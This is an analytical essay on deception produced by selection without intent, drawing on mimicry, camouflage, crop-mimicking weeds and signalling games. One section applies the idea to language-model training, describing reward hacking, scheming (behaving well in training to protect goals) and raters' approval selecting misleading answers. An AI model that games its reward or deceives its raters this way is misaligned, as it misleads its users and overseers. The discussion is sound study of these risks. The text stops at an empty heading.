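# Deception produced by selection without intent, in nature, institutions and AI training

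## What does it mean to deceive without intending to?

Many hoverflies have the yellow and black stripes of a wasp. They have no sting and birds can eat them safely, but the stripes protect them. *Cognitive Dimensions of Predator Responses to Imperfect Mimicry* (Chittka and Osorio, 2007) describes a 1935 experiment by Mostler that showed this. Inexperienced birds raised in a laboratory attacked wasps, bees and hoverflies alike. After encountering a wasp, they also avoided hoverflies, even some that look to a human like poor imitations of a wasp.

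Biologists describe a harmless fly that looks like a wasp as deceiving birds, though the fly planned nothing. The usual explanation is selection, a process in which variants become more or less common according to their effects, with no foresight needed. Birds ate fewer of the flies that looked a little more like wasps, and those flies left more offspring. The birds are the selector, because their choices determine which variants persist. They use stripes as a proxy because they cannot see whether an insect can sting. An education ministry that judges schools by test scores is in a similar position, and so are the people who rate an AI model's answers. In all three cases, whether selection on an imperfect proxy is enough by itself to produce systematic deception depends partly on what counts as deception.

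A bird that avoids a harmless mimic may not believe anything false. In *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*, Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2025) printed model insects that ranged from fly to wasp and fixed them to the lids of small dishes. Wild great tits found a mealworm under every print except the full wasp. After about ten days, the birds were opening all the mimics before the wasps, but they left the most wasp-like mimics, which were three-quarters wasp, until later than the others. So a bird can tell two insects apart and still hesitate. Chittka and Osorio had already suggested that, because a close look takes time and prey escapes, a bird in a hurry may do best to avoid anything similar to a wasp. Such a bird can avoid a fly without believing it is a wasp.

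A working definition should therefore be based on the receiver's response. Functional deception is a signal or appearance that persists because it benefits the sender by leading a receiver to respond as if something false were true, whether or not the sender intends this. The sender is whatever gives off the signal or appearance, and the receiver is whatever responds to it.

### Definitions that require intent

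Many philosophers would refuse to call the fly a deceiver. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) starts from the dictionary definition of deceiving, "to cause to believe what is false", and finds it far too broad. Under that definition, a white object that looks red under red light would deceive. So would a woman who announces a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, to a friend who assumes she means C. S. Lewis. The traditional definition therefore requires that a deceiver cause the false belief intentionally, and know or believe that it is false. Some philosophers accept that deceiving can be inadvertent. Others reserve "deceive" for intentional cases and use "mislead" for causing false beliefs with or without intent.

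Philosophers disagree about how much a deceiver must know. Suppose Michael has no opinion about whether a bridge is safe, persuades Gertrude that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous. Under Thomas Carson's version of the definition, Michael has deceived Gertrude, because it is enough that he did not believe the bridge was safe. He must still have intended her to believe it was.

Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, set out a dilemma about whether deception requires intention. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* copy the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that fly down. Requiring intention distinguishes deception from honest mistakes, but it excludes these fireflies. If the definition simply drops that requirement, it includes the fireflies along with every honest mistake.

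### Definitions by function

Biologists usually fill the gap with benefit. Searcy and Nowicki (2005), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, count a misleading signal as deceptive when the receiver's response benefits the signaller, and do not require that the receiver lose anything. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *Signals* (2010), put numbers on the misleading part. The information that a signal *m* carries about a state of the world *q* is

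I(*m*, *q*) = log₂ [ P(*q* | *m*) / P(*q*) ]

where P(*q*) is the probability of the state and P(*q* | *m*) is its probability given the signal. Suppose that a garden holds a hundred insects: ten wasps, ten striped flies and eighty plain ones. Stripes raise the probability of "wasp" from 0.1 to 0.5, which comes to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. When the insect is in fact a fly, those bits are misinformation, because the signal has raised the probability of something that is not so. Skyrms's definition, in the reconstruction that Artiga and Paternotte discuss, adds two conditions. The sender must systematically do better, and the receiver worse, than if the receiver had made its own best response to the true state. The fly survives and the bird misses a meal, so the hoverfly qualifies.

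Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) argue in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* that this account of deception is too broad. One of Skyrms's examples comes from signalling games, which are mathematical models of communication. A sender uses the same signal for two different states, so the receiver can't tell them apart and chooses an action with a payoff of 8 in either. If the receiver knew the state, its payoff would rise to 10 and the sender's would fall from 10 to 2. Skyrms counts this as deception, but Shea and colleagues call it withholding information because the receiver never acts on anything false. They reserve the word "deception" for signals with false content, where a signal's content is, roughly, the state of the world that makes it worthwhile for both sender and receiver to keep using the signal.

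Artiga and Paternotte object that the conditions about benefit and harm exclude too many cases. A stick insect that escapes notice doesn't harm a bird if other prey is plentiful. People tell white lies that help the hearer, and sometimes lies that harm the teller. Artiga and Paternotte instead define deception by function, meaning the effect that explains why something exists. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because pumping explains why hearts exist. A state is deceptive if it has the function of misinforming someone, or of keeping information from them, and it does misinform. The definition covers both human lies, where the function comes from the speaker's intention, and the signals of fireflies, where it comes from natural selection.

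Artiga and Paternotte admit that they found no real case in nature of deception that helps its target or harms its sender, and had to invent examples. That is a good reason to keep the sender's benefit in a working definition for questions about selection, where a misleading trait normally spreads because it benefits its bearer. The words "persists because" in the definition cover the rest of their account, that the misleading effect explains why the trait is there.

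### Error and manipulation

The main objection to functional definitions is that, without a requirement of intention, they would count as deception mere error, or any way of getting another creature to do what suits the sender. The objection about error has a fairly good answer. Tufted capuchin monkeys sometimes give an alarm call when no predator is near, and the call scatters dominant animals away from food. A capuchin may also call because it has mistaken something for a predator. Both calls misinform, but alarm calls in general exist because they have often enough accompanied real predators. The mistaken call therefore does not have the function of misleading, and Artiga and Paternotte class it as error.

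The philosopher Gregory McWhirter proposed a different correction to Skyrms's measure, which registers misinformation even when everyone in a population uses a signal in the same loose way. McWhirter argues that receivers will then have learned what the signal is worth, so nobody is being deceived. He defines deception as a departure from current usage that benefits the sender and harms the receiver. Artiga and Paternotte see this as a possible objection to their own account, because present usage and payoffs would determine what is deceptive and a trait's history would not matter. They answer with a thought experiment in which a sudden mutation makes a fraction of a population misuse a signal. McWhirter's definition would count this as deception, but the misuse became common through the mutation, not because of its effect, so they think it is closer to a collective mistake. Still, McWhirter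 is surely right that exaggeration may persist without misleading anyone if, for example, every job applicant exaggerates and every employer discounts accordingly. A case for functional deception therefore has to show that receivers still respond wrongly.

Another objection is that receivers evolve too, so a deceptive trait might never last long enough to acquire a function. Artiga and Paternotte answer that a trait's recent history is enough to give it a function, even if the trait hasn't spread to the whole population.

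Manipulation is a harder case. Some parasites of the genus *Microphallus* make the small crustaceans they live in swim at the surface, where predators eat them and the parasite reaches its next host. The parasite benefits and selection explains the behaviour, but it seems wrong to say that the parasite has deceived anyone. Those who hold that deception requires intent have met the same problem. Andrew does not deceive Ben if he operates on Ben's brain to make him believe in English vampires, but he does if he convinces Ben by writing a book that purports to prove they exist. On this view, the difference is that the false belief has to come from evidence. Artiga and Paternotte concede in a footnote that a full theory may need a condition like this, and the words "signal or appearance" supply a rough one. The preface to *Deception and Self-Deception* (2025) recounts that Vladimir Krstić once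 planned to defend the view that deception is a kind of manipulation, but gave it up partly because of their paper.

*Deception as Mimicry* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2023) narrows the definition further. A deceptive trait now has to produce a false representation in the receiver by partly copying something else, so merely hiding the truth is no longer enough. This sensibly excludes monarch and viceroy butterflies, which look alike and both taste bad, because a bird that avoids either has made no mistake. But the requirement of false representation is hard to apply to the hurried bird, which may avoid a striped fly without representing it as a wasp. It is therefore safer to look at the receiver's response.

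Part of this dispute is about the word "deceive". Readers who reserve it for intentional acts can substitute "systematically mislead" throughout without changing the question about selection. But whether something misleads by accident or because misleading has brought an advantage in the past is a question about causes, which evidence can settle.

### Three routes to the same behaviour

A functional definition of deception leaves open how the misleading behaviour arose. Piping plovers, for example, feign injury. This habit could spread by selection, without any plover understanding why it helped, if parents that happened to flutter lamely near a predator lost fewer chicks and their offspring inherited the tendency.

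Reinforcement can produce deception within a single animal's lifetime. Yeroen, a chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo, hurt a hand in a fight with a male called Nikkie. Afterwards, the primatologist Frans de Waal reported, Yeroen limped only when Nikkie was around. Perhaps the limp was real at first, Nikkie was gentler when Yeroen limped, and this reinforced the limp only around Nikkie. Or perhaps Yeroen planned it, with some understanding of what Nikkie would conclude. Only planning involves an intention to deceive, and de Waal's observation fits both explanations.

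Shea and colleagues point out that in evolution, learning and choice alike, the consequences of behaviour feed back and reshape the rules that govern later behaviour. This is why all three can produce behaviour that looks identical, though there should still be ways to distinguish them. A feigned limp that selection built should appear in birds with no experience of its benefits. One that reinforcement built should grow with reward and fade when the reward stops. A planner can limp the first time it would help, and can stop on learning that its audience knows the limp is fake. The processes also combine, since evolution produced the chimpanzee's capacity to learn and whatever capacity it has to plan. The fact that a behaviour evolved or was rewarded therefore does not show that it lacks intent, which has to be established in each case.

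### How strong is the claim?

"Selection produces deception" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

The most modest version of the claim is that selection *can* produce deception. One well-documented case would establish this, provided that the sender cannot plan, that receivers respond wrongly, and that the trait became common because they did. The definition can't show that the last condition is met, because it only specifies what would count as a case. The birds in Mostler's experiment responded wrongly, and the experiment with printed insects showed that protection rose with resemblance, but neither experiment traced the history of the flies.

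A stronger claim is that selection regularly produces deception whenever the selector has imperfect information. Striking examples cannot establish this, because people collect them and overlook the cases where no deception appeared. Testing the claim requires comparing populations, institutions or training runs, and counting those where the proxy was poor but nothing misleading appeared. An intervention would give better evidence, since deception should fall when the selector's information improves.

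The boldest claim is that selection on an imperfect signal produces deception *whatever else is present*. That would have to hold despite inspection, penalties, costly signals, shared interests between sender and receiver, and honest ways of earning the same reward. One stable counterexample would refute it. Claims about AI sometimes sound this broad even when they depend on more than selection. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, write that systems with enough capability and incentive "inevitably" deceive when outside conditions trigger it. Their claim requires capability, incentive and a trigger, and the capabilities they call essential include planning, which a hoverfly's stripes do not require.

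### The AI terms

A language model is a program that produces text. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts automatically, first to make the model good at predicting human writing and then to make it behave as its developers want. Much of the later stage uses reward. The model produces an output, the output receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters compare answers, a separate reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. The raters' approval is thus a proxy for what the developers wanted, such as a true and useful answer. Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way the designers did not want. Scheming means behaving well in training or tests as a deliberate strategy to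 gain power or protect the model's goals for later.

Error must again be distinguished from deception here, because language models often state falsehoods, such as references to articles that don't exist, only because they lack the facts. Chen and colleagues propose to count a falsehood as deception when it becomes more likely as it benefits the system more, recurs in similar situations, and measurably changes what the receiver believes and does. These are reasonable tests of whether a falsehood serves a function, and they don't require access to a model's mind. The survey's formal definition is less careful because it measures the receiver's error against what the *sender* believes, which brings back a mental state that the functional approach was meant to avoid.

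A proof that a model cannot scheme would rule out one kind of planned deception. But if raters preferred some misleading answers to honest ones, training could still have made such answers more common without the model planning anything.

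## How does natural selection produce camouflage and mimicry?

Many moths that rest on tree trunks by day match the bark. Selection can produce this match if the moths vary in colour, offspring tend to inherit their parents' colour, birds overlook well-matched moths more often than badly matched ones, and the overlooked moths leave more offspring. Under these conditions, the next generation will contain a larger share of well-matched moths. When a later mutation produces a closer match, it can spread in the same way, so small improvements accumulate.

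A bird that flies past a camouflaged moth behaves as if the tree trunk were bare, which benefits the moth. If the colour spread because of this benefit, the camouflage counts as functional deception, even though the moth need not know its own colour.

### How fast a small advantage spreads

Suppose that 60% of camouflaged moths escape birds for long enough to breed, and 50% of conspicuous ones do. Survivors of both forms have the same number of offspring, which look like their parents. If the camouflaged form makes up a share *p* of one generation, its share of the next is

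*p*′ = 0.6*p* / [0.6*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*)]

The expression in square brackets is the average survival rate of the population. The formula is a simple case of the replicator equation, the rule that a variant's share grows in proportion to how far its fitness exceeds the average. A form that starts at 1% of the population rises to about 1.2% in one generation.

The arithmetic is easier with odds, meaning the ratio of camouflaged to conspicuous moths:

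*p*′ / (1 − *p*′) = (0.6 / 0.5) × *p* / (1 − *p*)

The odds start at 1 to 99 and rise by a factor of 1.2 each generation, so they reach 1 to 1 after ln 99 / ln 1.2 generations, which is about 25. The camouflaged form is still only about 6% of the population after ten generations, but it is about 99% after fifty.

In this example, birds still eat 40% of the camouflaged moths. Camouflage can be poor and still spread, because its spread depends only on how the two survival rates compare. With survival rates of 51% and 50%, the same rise from 1% to half would take about 232 generations. If birds became equally good at finding both forms, the ratio of the survival rates would be 1 and the shares would stop changing.

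Real populations are less predictable. A lone camouflaged mutant has a 40% chance of dying before it breeds, so many useful mutations disappear by chance. Survival rates also change as birds learn, and mimics lose protection as they become more common.

### Peppered moths

The peppered moth, *Biston betularia*, has a pale speckled form and a dark form, which differ by a single gene. Dark moths became common in Britain in the nineteenth century, when soot blackened the trees, and they have declined rapidly since about 1970. Biologists long attributed both changes to birds, which would easily find dark moths on clean bark and pale moths on sooty bark. By the 1990s many doubted this explanation. Earlier experimenters had often pinned dead moths to tree trunks, where critics argued that moths don't normally rest, or had released far more moths than a wood would usually hold. One author suggested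 that bats were the important predators.

The geneticist Michael Majerus designed an experiment to meet these criticisms and ran it over six years in a rural garden near Cambridge. Each night he released one moth into each of twelve netting sleeves around randomly chosen branches, let the moths settle, and removed the sleeves before dawn. Moths rarely fly off in daylight, so he presumed that birds had eaten any moth missing four hours after sunrise. He died in 2009 without publishing the results. *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth* (Cook, Grant and colleagues, 2012) analysed them from the slides of a talk.

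Majerus had released 4,864 moths. Of the 342 dark ones, 100 (29%) disappeared, compared with 963 (21%) of the 4,522 pale ones. After allowing for differences between years, Cook and colleagues estimated that a dark moth's chance of surviving a day was 91% of a pale moth's (95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). Over two days, that would fall to about 83%. Because the moths live for several days, predation on this scale is enough to explain the dark form's long decline, which implies a disadvantage of roughly 10 to 20% per generation. Between 2001 and 2007, the dark form's share of moths caught nearby fell from 12% to 1%.

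The other criticisms did not hold up well either. Of 135 wild moths that Majerus found while climbing the trees, 35% were on trunks and 52% on side branches. In a separate experiment, bats ate 419 moths and showed no significant preference for either form.

This is selection observed in the wild. The forms are heritable, birds found one more easily than the other, and the local population changed as expected from the deaths. The evidence has some gaps. Majerus worked in a single garden and saw birds take only about a quarter of the missing moths, though those birds belonged to nine species. The work also measured only the decline of a form that no longer matched its background. It is an inference that birds drove the earlier rise of dark moths on sooty trees, but a strong one, since it requires only that the same birds overlook moths that match darker bark.

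### Moths that evolved on a screen

The birds in Majerus's garden chose between two forms that already existed. In *Visual Predators Select for Crypticity and Polymorphism in Virtual Prey*, Bond and Kamil (2002) let blue jays hunt moths that could evolve, to test whether predators' mistakes can also build camouflage gradually. The moths were grey triangles about 6 mm high on a computer screen with a speckled background. Each had a 117-byte genome that set the position and brightness of its wing patches. Four hand-reared jays searched the displays, half of which contained no moth. A jay that pecked a moth earned a food pellet, and a jay that found nothing pecked a green circle to move to the next display.

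Every day the jays searched for a new generation of 200 moths. A program then bred 200 more by recombining pairs of genomes and adding random mutations. A moth that the jays overlooked was 2.5 times as likely to become a parent as the average moth they found. Among the moths they found, those that took longest to find had a small advantage. Bond and Kamil ran the experiment three times from the same starting population, for 100 generations each time. They also simulated 200 control lines in which no jay saw the moths and all had an equal chance of breeding.

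In the hunted lines, an index of how well the moths' greys matched the background rose from 0.47 to 0.60, averaged over the last five generations. It drifted up in the control lines too, because the starting moths happened to match slightly worse than moths with such genomes usually do, but all three hunted lines finished significantly higher. The jays also missed more of the moths that scored higher on the index, finding 92% of those in the least camouflaged group and 76% in the most camouflaged.

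Bond and Kamil's experiment is unusually good evidence because it had control lines. They knew of only one earlier study, on guppies, that had compared many generations of selection by predators with an unselected control. But Bond and Kamil set the rule that overlooked moths breed more, so their experiment can't show that being overlooked matters this much in nature. Majerus's moths are better evidence for that.

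The jays' average accuracy barely changed during each run, even though the moths were getting harder to see. Jays found well-camouflaged moths more accurately when the rest of the population was also well camouflaged, apparently because they searched more carefully. So selection can make appearances steadily more misleading without making receivers wrong more often, if the receivers adjust. The jays also tended to look for moths like the last one they had found and to miss camouflaged moths of a different pattern. As a result, the moths became more varied, and a measure of their diversity rose from 0.27 to 0.53.

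A later attempt with wild birds was much less successful. Briolat, Hancock and Troscianko (2024), in *Adapting genetic algorithms for artificial evolution of visual patterns*, printed evolving patterns onto small oval shells, hid food underneath and set them out on trays of gravel. In each tray of four, the two patterns that birds attacked last became parents of the next generation. Crows hunted the shells in one run and mainly a robin did in the other, for a total of 1,296 shells. Camouflage improved only a little, and by some measures it got worse. In one of the better results, the colour difference between shells and gravel fell from 10.28 units to 9.32, but any difference above about 3 is easy to see.

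To find out why, Briolat and colleagues had twelve people search for similar targets on a screen. When the first generation could be almost any colour, as in the field, the results were no different from those of populations that bred at random. When the first generation's colours were close to those of the gravel, the camouflage improved consistently. Briolat and colleagues suggest that the searchers learned faster than the targets could evolve when the targets started out conspicuous, and that showing four targets together left a good deal to chance. An imperfect selector therefore does not always produce deception. The searchers made mistakes when the starting colours varied widely, but those mistakes did not favour the better-matched targets reliably enough for camouflage to build up.

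### How good does a mimic have to be?

In protective mimicry, harmless prey resembles something that predators avoid, as hoverflies resemble wasps. Selection keeps improving the resemblance only while some predator treats better copies differently from worse ones. The 3D-printed insects described earlier made it possible to measure how predators respond to such differences, including in forms that don't exist in nature.

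Great tits could still tell a print that was three-quarters wasp from a full wasp, so their hunting should favour even closer copies. Other predators were less discerning. Taylor and colleagues gave praying mantises, jumping spiders and crab spiders a bad experience with the wasp print, then showed them the intermediate ones. Mantises were as slow to attack a print that was half fly and half wasp as they were to attack the full wasp print. The same was probably true of crab spiders, though their results were less clear, while jumping spiders hesitated that much only when the print was three-quarters wasp. The samples were small, with eight mantises and nine jumping spiders, but the results suggest why so many hoverflies are mediocre mimics. Where mantises do most of the hunting, a fly that looks half like a wasp gains little from looking more like one.

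Some features of a mimic also matter more than others. Taylor and colleagues trained newly hatched chicks to expect a mealworm with a printed image of a fly and no food with one of a wasp. The chicks typically attacked the fly after 0.86 seconds and the wasp after 1.28, a delay that could let real prey escape. When the experimenters varied colour, size, pattern and shape separately, colour had the clearest effect on how long the chicks hesitated, size had some effect, and pattern and shape had little. A fly that matches a wasp's yellow but not its stripes may therefore be nearly as safe as one that matches both.

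These experiments measured how much protection each appearance would give, and so which appearances selection would favor, at least when predators face plastic insects that cannot sting, but no evolution took place in them. In the wild, where a mistake can be painful, a bird has more reason to avoid an insect it is unsure about, so a poor mimic may do better. The claim that selection produced the hoverfly's stripes is still an inference from how well they work now.

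### Mimicry for food and for mates

In aggressive mimicry the deceiver is the predator, as with the *Photuris* fireflies that lure males with copied mating flashes. A male that ignored every doubtful flash would be safe from them but would also miss real females, so selection doesn't simply remove the response that the predator exploits.

Sexual mimicry usually takes place within a species. *When honesty and cheating pay off* (Számadó, 2017) lists bluegill sunfish, damselflies and garter snakes as examples. Large male bluegills guard nests where females come to lay eggs. Some smaller males look and behave like females, which lets them get into a guarded nest and fertilise some of the eggs without building or defending a nest themselves.

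Nobody recorded either of these traits spreading. Biologists can observe that the false signal works and benefits the animal giving it, and they infer that earlier, cruder versions spread for the same reason. The inference is reasonable, but a count of survivors or a comparison with an unselected population would be stronger evidence.

### Weeds that look like rice

A bird hunting moths has no stake in what moths will look like in a thousand years, whereas a farmer pulling up weeds wants fewer of them. Even so, weeding by hand in Asian rice fields appears to have produced weeds that are harder to find.

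The Russian plant scientist Nikolai Vavilov proposed that some weeds had come to resemble crops because farmers removed the ones that didn't. Biologists now call this Vavilovian mimicry. McElroy, in *Vavilovian Mimicry* (2014), describes three parties to it: the crop, the weed that resembles it, and an "operator" that has to tell them apart.

Barnyard grass, *Echinochloa crus-galli*, is one of the worst weeds of rice. The ordinary form sprawls along the ground and often has red stems, but another form in rice paddies grows upright, has green stems, and looks very much like rice as a seedling. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Hiding in plain sight*, the biologist Kenneth Olsen explains that Asian farmers traditionally planted and weeded their paddies by hand, and noticed the weeds that stuck out. Plants that looked more like rice were more likely to survive and set seed, and this went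 on for hundreds of generations. Farmers also often mistook barnyard grass seedlings for rice and transplanted them into the paddies, according to GROW's *Revised Barnyardgrass Factsheet* (2025).

Farmers' weeding can favor weeds that look like rice even though the farmers want to get rid of them, because selection depends on which plants they pull up. More careful weeding may not help in the long run. It would remove more weeds this year, but if the survivors resembled rice more closely, the next generation would be even harder to spot. Great tits should have the same effect on hoverflies. A method that works regardless of a weed's appearance would avoid this problem. GROW recommends sowing rice into flooded fields, preferably under at least five inches of water, which controls barnyard grass better than sowing into dry soil.

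The best evidence that selection shaped the rice-like form comes from a genome study by Longjiang Fan of Zhejiang University, who led the work, Olsen and others. Fan recounts in *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry* that the group grew more than 800 samples of barnyard grass from across China in one experimental paddy in 2017, with three replicates of each. They grew about 250 of the samples again the next year. Plants that still differ when grown side by side probably differ in their genes. The group then compared the genomes of rice-like and ordinary plants from the Yangtze basin. The rice-like plants descended from ordinary ones about 1,000 years ago, through a relatively small number of ancestors. They showed signs of selection in stretches of DNA containing 87 genes that probably affect the plant's build, including *LAZY1*, which controls the angle at which shoots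 grow.

The date fits the explanation because it falls in the Song dynasty, when farmers may well have weeded more intensively. The population was growing fast, and a quick-maturing variety of rice allowed two harvests a year in the Yangtze basin. In ZJU's *Genomic sequencing on hardy weeds provides evidence on crop mimicry* (2019), Fan calls the process "unintentional selection similar to domestication".

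Genomes can show that selection occurred and roughly which traits it acted on, but not what caused it. For example, upright growth might have spread because it helped the weed compete for light among closely planted rice. Hand weeding is the more convincing explanation because it also accounts for the green stems. To test this directly, researchers could weed some paddies by eye and others at random, then compare the weeds after many generations.

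The United States offers a rough substitute for that test. Ordinary barnyard grass is a major weed there, but the rice-like form has never become widespread in the southern Mississippi valley, the main rice-growing region. Olsen suggests this is because American farmers use machines, so a weed gains little by looking like rice. The theory predicts this pattern, but Olsen's explanation is speculation, and the two regions differ in many other ways. Fan asks whether barnyard grass in Asia is now losing its resemblance to rice as herbicides replace hand weeding.

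### When the selector is a machine or a chemical

The operator can be a machine. Common vetch, a weed of lentil fields, normally has round seeds, but one form has flat seeds so much like lentils that farmers cannot sort them out. When Rowlands crossed the two forms, in work reported in 1959, the second generation had three round-seeded plants for every flat-seeded one, the ratio expected if a single gene makes the difference. McElroy quotes the agronomist Jack Harlan's remark that such a weed "needs only to fool a machine or winnowing process". Sorting equipment has no beliefs, but it treats flat vetch seeds like lentils, so farmers sow the vetch again with the next crop.

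Counting herbicide resistance as Vavilovian mimicry stretches the idea too far, because a resistant weed survives when the poison fails to kill it, not because a receiver mistakes it for a crop. McElroy would include it on the grounds that the weed "looks different" to the herbicide. McElroy's point about weeding robots is more persuasive. Robots with sensors would identify weeds by appearance, as hand weeders did, and so could again select for weeds that resemble crops.

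Rye started as a weed of wheat and barley in south-west Asia, and its Turkish name means "the plant that torments the wheat and barley". McElroy thinks that it first survived weeding by looking like those crops. Harvesting then favoured rye plants with larger grains that stayed attached until they were cut. These grains were real food, so a farmer who failed to weed out the rye could still eat it. When farmers took wheat and barley to places with colder winters and poorer soil, the rye mixed in with them grew better than either crop, and people began to plant it deliberately. The early stages of this history are inferred, since no record survives of how those farmers weeded, and very few other weeds have become crops.

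## When does selection keep signals honest?

Falling for a false signal usually harms the receiver, so selection acts on receivers as well as senders. *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls* (Wheeler and Hammerschmidt, 2012) explains that if a signal is false too often, selection should favour receivers that ignore it, so that senders no longer benefit from it and the signalling system collapses. Any signal that animals still respond to should therefore be true often enough for receivers to benefit from responding. This is the strongest biological argument against a general tendency towards deception.

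How often is often enough depends on the receiver's costs. Suppose that, compared with ignoring a signal, a response gains the receiver *g* when the signal is true and loses it *l* when the signal is false. If a share *p* of signals is true, responding pays as long as

*pg* > (1 − *p*)*l*, or *p* > *l* / (*g* + *l*)

A monkey that ignores a true alarm call may die, but one that flees from a false alarm loses little. If the gain from fleeing a true alarm (*g*) is 99 and the loss from fleeing a false one (*l*) is 1, fleeing benefits the monkey on average as long as more than one alarm in a hundred is true. So the argument guarantees only that receivers do not lose on average by responding, which can hold even when most signals are false.

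Receivers can also become choosier about a signal without ignoring it altogether. Tufted capuchins, whose false alarms can scatter rivals away from food, ignore alarms more often when competing for food. They look around about as often as usual but run away less, so they save energy and keep their place at the food. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt found little or no difference in sound between true and false alarms. When they played false alarms to monkeys that were not competing for food, the monkeys reacted as often as they did to true ones. Capuchins therefore seem to judge an alarm by the situation, although they may ignore every kind of call while competing for food.

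### Mimics that become too common

A bird that avoids striped insects escapes a sting when the insect is a wasp but misses a meal when it is a fly. If a sting is as bad as missing four meals, avoiding stripes pays off as long as more than a fifth of striped insects are wasps. Ten wasps would therefore protect just under forty flies. With more flies than that, birds would do better to attack anything striped, and stripes would no longer protect either insect. Biologists call this negative frequency dependence, meaning that a trait's advantage shrinks as the trait becomes more common.

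In 2001 David Pfennig, William Harcombe and Karin Pfennig published a field test of the most extreme case, in which the dangerous species is absent. Coral snakes have coloured rings and a deadly bite, and harmless kingsnakes have similar rings. According to Endeavors, a University of North Carolina magazine, the team made well over a thousand clay snakes and set them out in threes. Each set had a ringed snake, a plain brown one, and one with the same bright colours as the rings but in lengthwise stripes, in case predators avoided all bright colours. They collected the snakes after about a month, and Karin Pfennig scored the tooth marks without knowing where each snake had been.

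Predators that attacked at random would have aimed a third of their attacks at the ringed snakes. In the parts of Arizona where coral snakes live, the figure was about 13%. Outside the coral snakes' range it was about 50% in Arizona and 65% in North Carolina, so the rings increased the risk of attack there. University of Texas at Austin's *snakes faking dangerous colors are protected only in coral snake habitat* (2001) also reports that, across the 40 sites, attacks on ringed snakes rose gradually as coral snakes became rarer towards the north and at higher altitudes.

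The Pfennigs think that predators inherit their fear of rings, because an animal that had to learn it from a coral snake would probably die. If so, the predators adjusted over generations. But some of the Arizona sites that differed were within about three miles of each other, a distance a coyote can cover in a night, so inheritance may not be the whole explanation.

In *Mimicry on the edge*, Harper and Pfennig (2007) compared places where venomous coral snakes and the harmless scarlet kingsnakes that mimic them live in different proportions. Museum records suggest that coral snakes outnumber kingsnakes in Florida but are much rarer than kingsnakes in southern North Carolina. In North Carolina, predators attacked 21 of 300 clay snakes. On average, close copies of a coral snake received 13% of the attacks at each site, poorer copies 41% and plain brown snakes 47%. Predators in Florida attacked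 only nine of 300, too few to show whether they treated good and poor copies differently. In theory, predators take more risks where coral snakes are rare, so only a close copy still deters them. The real kingsnakes fit this theory, because those in North Carolina match coral snakes more closely than those in Florida do. When true signals are rare, selection can therefore make false signals resemble them more closely.

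Two other studies address relative numbers more directly. *Frequency dependence shapes the adaptive landscape of imperfect Batesian mimicry* reports that, in experiments with artificial butterflies, mimicry broke down in Costa Rica, where the mimic is about as common as the species it resembles. Under the formula, that would mean attacking the defended butterfly is only about as bad for a predator as missing a meal. Shine, Brown and Goiran (2022), in *Frequency-dependent Batesian mimicry maintains colour polymorphism in a sea snake population*, followed harmless sea snakes in New Caledonia for 18 years. The snakes have three colour forms, and each form gained more newborns and immigrants in years when it was unusually rare and fewer when it was unusually common. This is good evidence of frequency dependence, but the surveys counted snakes, not attacks, so attributing the pattern to mimicry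 is an interpretation.

### How much lying can a signal survive?

A harmless mimic exploits another species' true signal. In courtship, true and false signals can come from the same population, and Shea and colleagues use a mating game to show how the two can coexist.

Males in the game are of high or low quality, which females cannot see. A male gets 2 if he mates and 1 if he does not. A female gets 2 if she mates with a high-quality male, 0 if she mates with a low-quality one, and 1 if she refuses, since she can mate elsewhere. Males can choose whether to display. Displaying reduces a high-quality male's payoff by ¼ and a low-quality male's by ½.

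Suppose that a third of males are of high quality. If only they displayed, females would accept every male that did. A low-quality male could then get 2 − ½ = 1.5 by displaying, instead of 1, so honesty would not last. If all males displayed, a female who accepted one would get 2 × ⅓, or about 0.67, and would do better to refuse. Between these extremes is a mixture in which nobody gains by changing:

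- Accepting a displaying male gives a female 2*p*, where *p* is the share of displays that are true, and refusing gives her 1. She is indifferent when *p* is ½.
- For half of all displays to be true, equal numbers of high- and low-quality males must display. All the high-quality males do, and they make up a third of the population, so half of the remaining two-thirds must display falsely.
- If females accept a share *a* of displays, a low-quality male gets 1 + *a* − ½ by displaying and 1 by not displaying. He is indifferent when *a* is ½.
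- A high-quality male then gets 1 + ½ − ¼ = 1.25 by displaying, so he always does.

(In Shea and colleagues' own example, a third of the low-quality males display falsely, which implies that a quarter of all males are of high quality.)

At this point the display still carries information, because it raises the probability that a male is of high quality from a third to a half. That is about 0.58 bits on Skyrms's measure, compared with 1.58 bits if every display were true. But females get an average payoff of 1, the same as if they refused every male, whereas complete honesty would give them 1.33, so lying has removed all the benefit they could have got from the signal. A signalling system can therefore stay informative, as the argument about receivers predicts, and still contain as much deception as its receivers will tolerate.

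The outcome depends on the loss a male incurs by making a false display. Acceptance is worth 1 to a male, so if the loss is greater than 1, no low-quality male can gain from a false display and every display is true. If the loss is between ¼ and 1, there is a stable mixture. If it is below ¼, females would accept too few displays for even high-quality males to benefit from displaying, and signalling would collapse.

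Within the middle range, raising the cost of a false display does not make false displays rarer in the long run. It deters some low-quality males at first, but females then find displays more reliable and accept more of them, which makes lying worthwhile again. At a cost of 0.9, females accept 90% of displays, and half of those are still false. Lying disappears only when the cost passes 1. Changing the females' payoffs has a more gradual effect. If mating with a low-quality male gave a female −1 instead of 0, she would need two-thirds of displays to be true, and only a quarter of low-quality males would display falsely.

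### Must an honest signal be expensive?

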